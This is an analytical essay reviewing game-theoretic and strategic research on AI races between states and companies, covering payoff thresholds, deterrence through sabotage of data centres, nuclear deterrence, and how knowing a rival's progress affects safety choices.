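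Both papers address something narrower than American policy as a whole. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in Washington in 2024 was that the United States should keep a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. An official with that aim could accept their whole argument without changing any policy.

### Institutions that set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that plans should centre on the arrival of a sufficiently capable model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they look for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue,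 however, that AI's effects will arrive as fast as people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They propose to reform institutions and to make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

If they are right, a seven-month lead in models gives little advantage to a country whose army and industry need years to make use of them. *Against racing to AGI* cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who came to a similar view from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. They doubt that anyone can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

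The political scientist James Fearon explains why in the Perry World House and RAND collection. Suppose AGI produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm. People still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions, and they have conflicting interests and know things they do not share. The armed forces then have to learn to use the drones, which takes thousands more decisions.

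This argument is weakest where AI does not depend on people or factories, as in a cyberattack. If AI agents and robots could run whole companies by themselves, the pace would depend on AI's capability, though Fearon expects robots to need time to adapt too.

### Whether a lead gives a decisive advantage

Much of the disagreement is about how much advantage a lead gives. For that advantage to be decisive, a developer must get far enough ahead, and the lead must be effective against rivals with nuclear weapons.

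*Against racing to AGI* doubts that anyone can get far enough ahead. If AI improved through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage would depend on the size of the gap, and no particular level would win the race. A follower can narrow the gap by training its own model on the answers of the leader's model or by stealing that model. The paper puts AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level keeps out the best-funded spies. An intelligence explosion might still open a wide gap, but that is also when the leader would be most likely to lose control.

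Fearon doubts that growth from AGI would give the United States much power over a nuclear-armed China, even if it opened a huge gap between them. Following Thomas Schelling, he thinks nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American wealth and thousands of extra warheads have not even stopped its weapons programme.

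To change this, AGI would have to either destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or stop them all afterwards. Destroying them before launch would require hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps, all essential, and each has a 99.9% chance of working, the whole plan works about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it works about 90% of the time, which still leaves the attacker a one in ten chance of losing cities. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further with decoys, or by moving its submarines into a large lake where the enemy's navy cannot follow. Hackers might disable the command system, but only for a while, and the defender can disconnect its most important parts from outside networks.

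Perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a nuclear bomb doesn't have to arrive on a missile. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why a small nuclear device should be different. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Fearon concedes that AI that could control people's minds would defeat his argument, though people might then have more pressing problems than nuclear strategy. He also accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its rival does not consider vital, or help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. And if AGI weakened existing deterrents, the effort to restore them could be dangerous.

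Fearon's case is very strong against the idea that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but weaker against slower kinds of dominance. A country with far better AI might control most of the world's trade, draw non-nuclear states to its side, and damage its rival with cyberattacks that are each too small to justify a nuclear response. Fearon replies that a state can answer any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. But a state whose position weakens gradually may never reach a point where its threat to do so is believable.

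If Fearon is right and everyone knows it, much of the disagreement between the first three accounts disappears. The prize Aschenbrenner describes would not exist, and neither would the main motive for sabotage in Hendrycks and colleagues' account, or the most likely cause of war and the main reason to race in Katzke and Futerman's. It matters that everyone knows it because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same Perry World House and RAND collection, leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A false belief that a rival is close to a decisive advantage could start a war as easily as a true one.

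### Whether the leader would keep control

Aschenbrenner agrees with Katzke and Futerman that very fast progress makes AI harder to control. He infers that a country needs a lead so that it can slow down later, while Katzke and Futerman infer that it should not start racing. They give an example of how little can separate the two conclusions. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would then build it, but would not if it put the chance of losing control at 30%. The 20% could also change, because China is more likely to build superintelligence if it thinks the United States is doing so.

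Supporters of racing say slowing down gains little, because safety researchers need advanced models to study. *Against racing to AGI* replies that when AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. This reply would fail if a race brought enough extra people and computing power into safety work, but a race is more likely to draw people and computing power away from it.

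Fearon's reassurance covers only what China might do with AGI. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own.

### Whether sabotage keeps the peace

Aschenbrenner would protect data centres with the threat of nuclear retaliation, while MAIM, the deterrence scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, works only if data centres stay vulnerable. If China believed the American threat, it could no longer deter an American project. If China did not believe the threat and attacked, the United States would have to choose between backing down and nuclear war.

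Better security can make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that well-protected projects may resist hackers and saboteurs but not missiles. As the milder options stop working, deterrence comes to depend on the most dangerous one, and a state might bomb a data centre because it has misjudged what is inside. Sabotage can at best delay dangerous training runs, because it does little to stop better algorithms and chips, which will eventually make such runs possible in smaller facilities. The delay could still be valuable, because a race carries its own risk of nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether that risk is greater than MAIM's.

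MAIM also assumes that rivals want to attack. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could, and put the technology to better use. China would then have no interest in destroying American projects. Secrecy is another difficulty. Covert sabotage may slow the victim down, but it won't deter a victim who mistakes it for an ordinary engineering failure.

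Other researchers at RAND want to avoid relying on such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare against AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster however the technology develops. They would not try to win the race or slow it down.

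### What would favour each account

The best evidence for Aschenbrenner would be a lead of a year or less that gave a state an ability its rivals could not counter, such as continuously tracking all their missile submarines. A gap between leaders and followers that kept growing, measured in months, would also help his case. In 2024 he warned that the United States would leak its key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but a Chinese lag of a few months is consistent with either theft or good Chinese research.

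A government visibly holding back a project because it fears sabotage would be evidence for MAIM. An attack that led to retaliation and more attacks would fit Root's equilibrium better. Peace alone would prove little, since Fearon also expects it.

Katzke and Futerman's argument would gain support if control methods that worked on one generation of models kept failing on the next, or if governments that came to believe AI could give a decisive advantage began planning strikes on data centres. It would lose support if the methods kept working while models improved very rapidly.

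China may be the best test of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's account. Its models are behind those of the United States, but its government is pushing hard for wide adoption. If China gets as much economic and military benefit from AI as the United States does, institutions matter more than a lead in models. The leading models have also failed to do Epoch AI's own work to an employee's standard, which fits the account. The account will be much less plausible if that shortfall disappears within a year or two and AI agents start to replace organisations, rather than depend on them to adapt.

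Most of this evidence will arrive after governments have decided whether to race. Until it arrives, an official who asks for a realistic policy could reasonably be offered a crash programme, a plan to sabotage one, a treaty, or a reform of the civil service. Advice to "be realistic" does not help the official choose among these. That requires a reasoned estimate of what a lead is worth, how likely its holder is to lose control, and what a frightened rival would do.

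## How a higher estimate of catastrophe changes the best move

A government that had such estimates could combine them in a few lines of algebra. The LessWrong essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, does this with *q*, the winner's chance of losing control, *V*, the value of winning the race safely, and *D*, the size of the loss in a catastrophe. The essay assigns a value of 0 to the outcome where neither side builds superintelligence, since nothing changes.

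### The basic threshold

Suppose the rival pauses. A side that also pauses gets 0. A side that races is sure to win, but it may lose control of what it builds. It gains *V* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* with probability *q*, so racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. That is more than 0 only if *q* is below *V*/(*V* + *D*).

If the rival races, a side that pauses is sure to lose. The essay assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so pausing alone is worth −(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel and each side expects −*qD*. Racing therefore beats pausing alone by (1 − *q*)*V*, which is positive unless loss of control is certain.

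So a higher *q* can change a side's best move against a rival that pauses, but not against a rival that races. Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If *V* is 1 and *D* is 9, the threshold is 10%, and the payoffs on either side of it look like this:

| | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
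| *q* = 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay calls a ratio of nine conservative and a ratio of 99 plausible. It responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". On this model, Ash is right only about people who value winning more than they dread catastrophe.

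The threshold doesn't depend on how terrible it would be to lose, which Ash also worried about. A worse defeat raises the trust that a pause requires, but it can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A milder defeat matters when *q* is very low. If losing is only half as bad as winning is good, and *D* is still nine times *V*, both sides would rather race together than pause together whenever *q* is below about 2.7%, so neither would want an agreement.

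The argument is weakest on the ratio of *D* to *V*, or how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a victory would be. Analysts can gather evidence about *q*, but this ratio depends partly on what a leader cares about. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone who wants to shape the future of the universe might put *V* as high as *D*, and that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would prevent his death. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still be on opposite sides of the threshold.

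The Manhattan Project suggests how high the ratio can go. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any such chance. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. If three in a million is *V*/(*V* + *D*), Compton considered the end of the world about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. Polborn calls the precision of the calculated risk "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. He thinks 1% might have been a more realistic figure, which would have ended the project under Compton's rule.

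Some of the people running AI companies already give estimates high enough to matter. According to the LessWrong essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. Their stated preferences also fit a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. He said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. These answers didn't commit either of them to anything, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma who answered honestly would have said no, because they would prefer to keep racing even if every competitor paused.

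### When racing only improves the odds

In the essay's model, a side that races against a paused rival always wins. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, two countries never stop developing AI. Each chooses either to develop it at a baseline speed or to accelerate by taking resources away from safety, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first.

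The country that comes first receives a payoff *A* and the other a smaller payoff *B* (the letters no longer stand for players). If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' expected payoffs by *c*.

Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but the country also loses *c* by accelerating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is smaller than the gain and a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

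Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone, before costs, is 0.3 × 80, or 24. With a cost of 10, a country gets 74 by accelerating alone and 60 if both stay at the baseline, so it accelerates. With a cost of 30, it gets 54 by accelerating alone, which is worse than the 60 from both staying at the baseline. Since *c* is an expected cost, a catastrophe that would cost 400 reaches the threshold of 24 when acceleration raises its probability by 6 percentage points.

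In this version, a country can change its mind without becoming more afraid of AI. If *x* is 0.4 instead of 0.2, because cutting safety adds little speed or because a follower can copy the leader, the threshold drops from 24 to 8. A loss of 10, which was too small to prevent a race, is now large enough. Evidence that racing is a poor way to win can have the same effect as evidence that it is dangerous, and may be easier to collect.

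The report also lets the countries choose repeatedly, earning ordinary returns from their AI in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1 more per round than it would if both stayed at the baseline. It would collect that extra income for nine rounds on average before AGI arrived, so the cost needed to prevent a race rises from 24 to 33. Commercial success can therefore keep a race going even when the countries agree about the final danger. If the baseline is more profitable, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products, the same effect favours restraint, and it is strongest while AGI is far off.

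### When the rival is already racing

In both models, a side will not pause while its rival races, however large the catastrophe. The catastrophe term appears in the payoffs from both racing and pausing, so it cancels out when the two are compared.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect. He says the RAND report models countries deciding whether to start a race, while his own model covers countries already in one, each assuming the other will accelerate. He defines a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He doubts that even a serious accident would slow the race if the winner still takes everything. Legal liability could slow it, because a penalty that falls only on the developer does not cancel, though he concedes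 that nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction.

If Tan is right, a government that learns how dangerous AI is before it decides that its rival is racing may pause, but one that learns this afterwards will race anyway. His result assumes that one side's restraint leaves the shared danger unchanged. The LessWrong essay's author notes in a comment that if the loser's AI could also escape control, a second racer would add to the danger, and pausing could then be the best move whatever the rival did.

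*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models two states that can each race or pause. Pausing means developing slowly with full precautions, so one side ends up with superintelligence even if both pause. A paused state can still win, and if it does, it wins safely. A state that races has a better chance of winning but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The paper counts a safe win as 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe in the same unit. The loser gets 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which runs from 0 to 1, so at an advantage of 1 the loser gets nothing.

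With two equally capable states, a winner's advantage of 1, and an uncertainty of 0.1 (which sets how strongly speed and skill decide the outcome), a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82% of the time. Its gain from racing equals its share of the danger when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If a catastrophe is worse than that, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses.

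Against a rival that races, pausing becomes the best reply only when a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, because pausing alone reduces the risk so little. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the other still wins 82% of the time, and its win still carries a 15% risk, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%. The state that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning for a reduction of less than three percentage points.

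Both thresholds fall when winning matters less:

| Winner's advantage | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

The numbers in the table measure how bad a catastrophe would be, as multiples of the value of a safe win. For equal states, they are the thresholds between three of the paper's four "worlds". In Preemption, below the first threshold, both states race. Trust, between the two thresholds, is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, above the second, each state pauses whatever the other does.

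The fourth world, Subversion, can arise only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states chose the same policy, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader's best move is then to pause, whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. But the follower races, because this raises its chance of winning from one in ten to about one in three. By the paper's formulas, the follower prefers to pause only once a catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. An American government convinced of the danger might therefore still face the harder task of convincing whichever state was behind.

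These thresholds are low partly because of the paper's assumptions. At the same 15% risk, the LessWrong formula requires a catastrophe 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The paper's figure is only 1.6, mainly because each of two paused states already has a 50% chance of winning safely, so racing adds less. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe. If a paused winner still had a 5% chance of catastrophe, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 under a simple extension of the formulas.

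The uncertainty setting matters even more. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that can't tell whether a sprint would succeed has less reason to sprint. This counts against the hope that understanding leads to restraint, since an account that made the path to superintelligence clearer would make racing more attractive, even if it left the estimate of danger unchanged.

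### Companies that can choose their speed

Real developers have more choices than racing and pausing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each choose any speed from a standstill to full speed, and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the leading company is level with safety research or behind it. Once it gets ahead, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) may rise as the gap widens. The companies can "pace" by advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

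A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's technology improves. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability than pacing in each unit of time. If both companies race, each gains (1 − *g*)α from its own extra progress and loses (1 − *g*)β from its rival's, for a net gain of (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this net gain, racing together is more profitable than pacing together, and pacing cannot last.

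If a company's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress will hurt the company whether or not it slows down, so by slowing down it gives up the full (1 − *g*)α. Racing therefore remains stable until the hazard exceeds that larger figure. Above it, only pacing is stable. Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

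In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Starting level with safety, each company would earn 0.40 if both paced and 0.345 if both raced, in units of its starting profit. But a company with a small lead would earn 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing. Pacing together is worth 16% more than racing together, but the companies may miss out on that gain because a company that slows down alone earns 1.5% less than if both raced. With these payoffs, even a modest promise from the rival could be worth a lot, provided each company can promptly see what the other has built.

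Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a company that keeps level with it has less to give up. If safety research moves at nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient companies are also more willing to pace, since they care more about the dangers that come late in a race.

In the model, an accurate estimate of the hazard can also arrive too late to lead to pacing. If both companies are already far ahead of safety by then, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long, and is itself so dangerous, that they prefer to keep racing even under the strategy designed to produce restraint.

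Fudenberg and Koh had studied a simpler case in July, in which a company that stops can't start again. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both have stopped by the time the risk of disaster in the next step of development equals the proportional rise in profit it would bring. Companies would go ahead with a year of work that would permanently raise profit by 20% and carried a 10% risk of disaster, but not if the risk were 30%. In both papers, companies consider only lost profits. Executives who also cared about everyone else would stop sooner, so the results may be too pessimistic.

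Polborn's model gives much less reason for hope when choices are gradual. Its players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. The loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the chance of catastrophe, but loosening them makes a player stronger in the contest for the prize. Polborn finds that if a small advantage is likely to decide the contest, everyone drops all restrictions, even if the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

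Suppose a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as winning is good. By the LessWrong formula, nobody should race alone at a risk above about 1%. But suppose two tied companies can relax their rules in small steps. Each step adds 0.1% to the risk and, if only one company takes it, raises that company's chance of winning from a half to nearly one. The better odds are worth about half a prize and the added risk is as bad as losing about a tenth of a prize, so the company gains by taking the step. The other company then takes the same step, they are tied again, and both have the same reason to take the next one. After 100 steps, the risk is about 9.5% and neither company is any closer to winning.

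This is a serious problem for the idea of a single threshold, because a company can know the total risk exactly and reject it, yet still accept every step that leads to it. The problem is worst when small differences in capability decide the outcome. If users and governments keep buying from several companies, as they do now, each step gains a company less, and companies can hold back at a safer level.

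### Whether the prize grows with the danger

The analysis so far has assumed that *q* rises while *V* stays the same. Aschenbrenner thinks they rise together. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him calling a safety treaty fanciful, because if Washington and Beijing took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. He argues that being months behind could mean being behind forever, so either side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement.

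The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Take a government that puts *q* at 5%, *V* at 1 and *D* at 9. Its threshold is 10%, so it wants to race. After studying superintelligence properly, it triples its estimates of the danger, to 15%, and the prize, to 3. The threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%, so the government still wants to race. The RAND model treats the prize and the danger as independent, a limitation that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. In that model, tripling the gap between first and second place raises the harm needed to prevent a race from 24 to 72.

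Racing alone stops being worthwhile when the odds of catastrophe, *q*/(1 − *q*), are greater than *V*/*D*, the value of winning relative to the loss. A better understanding of AI brings the sides closer to cooperation only if it raises those odds by a larger factor than it raises *V*/*D*.

There are two good replies to Aschenbrenner. One is that *D* should rise too, because a government that has just realised how much superintelligence could bring should also realise that a catastrophe would forfeit those gains. If *D* triples along with *V*, the threshold returns to 10%. The other is that a pause may only postpone the gains from superintelligence. The LessWrong model assigns a mutual pause a value of 0, as if both sides gave up superintelligence for good. Suppose instead that they built it safely after the pause and split the gains, so that pausing together was worth half of *V* to each.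 The threshold is then half of *V*/(*V* + *D*). For the government above, it drops from 25% to 12.5%, so with its estimate of 15% the government now prefers a mutual pause.

Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind forever is a fear of losing, like Ash's. It makes a treaty more fragile, but it does not make cheating more attractive to a government that thinks winning the race would probably destroy it.

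The objection shows that warnings about danger are not enough, but not that understanding the race can't change it. Much depends on what a leader learns about the value of winning, and there is little public evidence on that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that people see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful. It cites the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by more than 30,000 people; the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, signed by 28 countries that year; and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

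All of this shows growing concern, but the model depends on the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of a win, and none of these measures includes the value of a win. Some of the evidence has also reversed. The paper cites the Biden administration's safety reporting rules, which the next administration dropped. It also mentions that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after public figures called for a ban on it in October 2025. American officials have meanwhile talked more about winning. It is quite possible that *q* and *V* have both risen in Washington since 2023 and that the threshold is no closer.

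### Racing at a loss

A company can also accept every number in these models, conclude that AGI isn't worth the risk, and build it anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed and the danger rises. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

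Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026). Other companies are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose five equal companies face a 20% risk of catastrophe, with *V* at 1 and *D* at 9, and a company that leaves the race gets nothing if another wins safely. If one company leaves and the other four carry on, it expects −1.80. If it stays, it has a one in five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so it expects −1.64. It therefore stays, even though all five would be better off if they all stopped and each got 0.

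This is consistent with the threshold, because at a risk of 20% the game is a stag hunt, and racing at a loss is its bad equilibrium. But it shows that a correct estimate achieves little when only individual companies hold it. None of the five has misjudged anything, and telling them again how dangerous AGI is would not change what they do.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what such companies lose by racing between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. If every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could otherwise race, the chance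 would still be 53.6%.

To get these results, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in the model chose to race that fast. The model therefore can't show that real companies would accept a 75% risk, but it does show how much competition would be needed to explain it. At that speed, the safety gain from another month of delay would be about eleven times the most that companies would forgo because they are impatient and bear only part of the danger. Their desire to beat each other has to account for the rest.

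The models differ on whether many rivals are more dangerous than two. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more companies generally mean more danger. In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals are the worst case, because a small step is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. If Polborn is right and the result also applies to countries, a contest between only the United States and China could be more reckless than one among many companies, although an agreement would involve fewer parties.

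Understanding their position gives companies a reason to ask for rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. This fits the events of September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, while their companies went on building. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics suspected established firms of wanting protection from new competitors. Companies with either motive would make much the same speeches but favor different rules. A company that wants to escape a losing race should accept a limit on its own speed, while one that wants protection should prefer rules that mostly burden newcomers.

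A single company can sometimes help by committing to go slower. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if the commitment is convincing, the company's competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so the danger falls much less than it would under a rule that binds everyone. In Polborn's model, all the players end up with the same restrictions, and how strict those can be depends only on the preferences of the player who values winning most, so persuading four companies out of five would not change the restrictions if the fifth was already the keenest to win.

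## What happens when rivals learn how far along each other is

A government has a reason to slow down when it learns how dangerous advanced AI is, and a reason to speed up when it learns that a rival is just behind. The same news can give it both reasons. If a new Chinese model is excellent at hacking, Washington learns that AI is more dangerous than it thought and that China is closer. An accurate account of the race would include both kinds of fact, so it could leave each side more afraid of AI but less willing to slow down.

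### The curse of too much information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) isolated the effect of knowing a rival's progress. Every team in their model knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. The cases differ only in what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, so *q* is 1 minus that level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win.

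Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and everyone can see that one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader took full precautions, the other team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. That would give the second team almost a 70% chance of a safe win, when otherwise it would get nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where its rival could overtake it only by dropping every precaution, so the leader wins but with a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the second team minds losing less, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6.

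Chance sets each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, since dropping all precautions never adds more than 1 to a score. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
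| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the third row, revealing the rival's capability nearly triples the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2. The winner therefore takes risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is less than 1 behind, which happens 44% of the time. More teams make a close rival more likely, so with five teams instead of two, the danger rises from 23% to 45%.

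The last row is an exception, because openness makes the race safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information in that case and keeping it secret when enmity is high, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability. In 2013 the paper described AI research as close to that condition, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. That is much less true in 2026, when companies can see that the length of the tasks their models complete is doubling every few months.

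### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up, made the players two states, and let the state with the lower score sometimes win. How much a small lead matters is the race's "decisiveness", *m*. If one state's score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where e is about 2.718. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, and as *m* grows the model approaches the earlier one.

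The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see when two states are exactly equal and both know it. The model's equations then imply that each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of *m* and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning if one state gives up 0.1 of safety | Chance of disaster in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
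| 12 | 77% | 81% |

If one state is ahead by a full point instead, the danger is much lower. At a decisiveness of 6, the leader takes every precaution and the other state gambles. The leader still wins about 85% of the time, so the overall chance of disaster is about 10%, compared with 63% when the two states are equal.

Openness leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that discover they are close to cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the benefit outweighs the harm unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is the most dangerous condition when *m* is above 6. Below 6, the most dangerous condition is for each state to know only its own capability. As decisiveness falls, closely matched states that can see each other gain less by cutting safety, so they quickly restore their precautions.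 States that can't see each other restore them more slowly, because much of the danger comes from weak states that expect to be behind. The comparison also depends on enmity. In the last row of the earlier table, openness made even a fully decisive race safer.

The leading American companies are close together and know it, which is the worst case in the model if their race is highly decisive. The race probably isn't that decisive now, because customers buy from several companies and second place is still worth a great deal. It could become so if AI takes over AI research and a lead of a few weeks starts to compound. The United States and China are further apart, but whether they count as far apart in the model depends on how much of the gap China could close by cutting back on safety.

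Decisiveness can also rise as a technology becomes better understood. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much extra effort would help, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more on development and less on safety relative to speed, which made the race more dangerous even before anyone learned more about the enemy.

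The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which probably makes it too optimistic about AI, because companies that end up behind also train and test powerful models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, states take fewer precautions, because each state's care is partly wasted if its rival is careless. If both states' precautions matter equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose only about 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

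### When progress stays hidden

Both models have a single round, in which each side gets its information, chooses a safety level and finds out who won. Neither side can offer to hold back for as long as the other does, so it can use knowledge of its rival's position only to decide how hard to compete.

Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, in which two companies can change speed at any time, allows for such a bargain. Each company can keep pace with safety research and threaten to race if the other does. The threat works only if a company can find out that its rival has cheated. In an extension of the model, a company's new technology stays hidden for a fixed time, until the company deploys it. A company that cheats can race for that whole period while its rival holds back, and it keeps its lead even if the rival then races.

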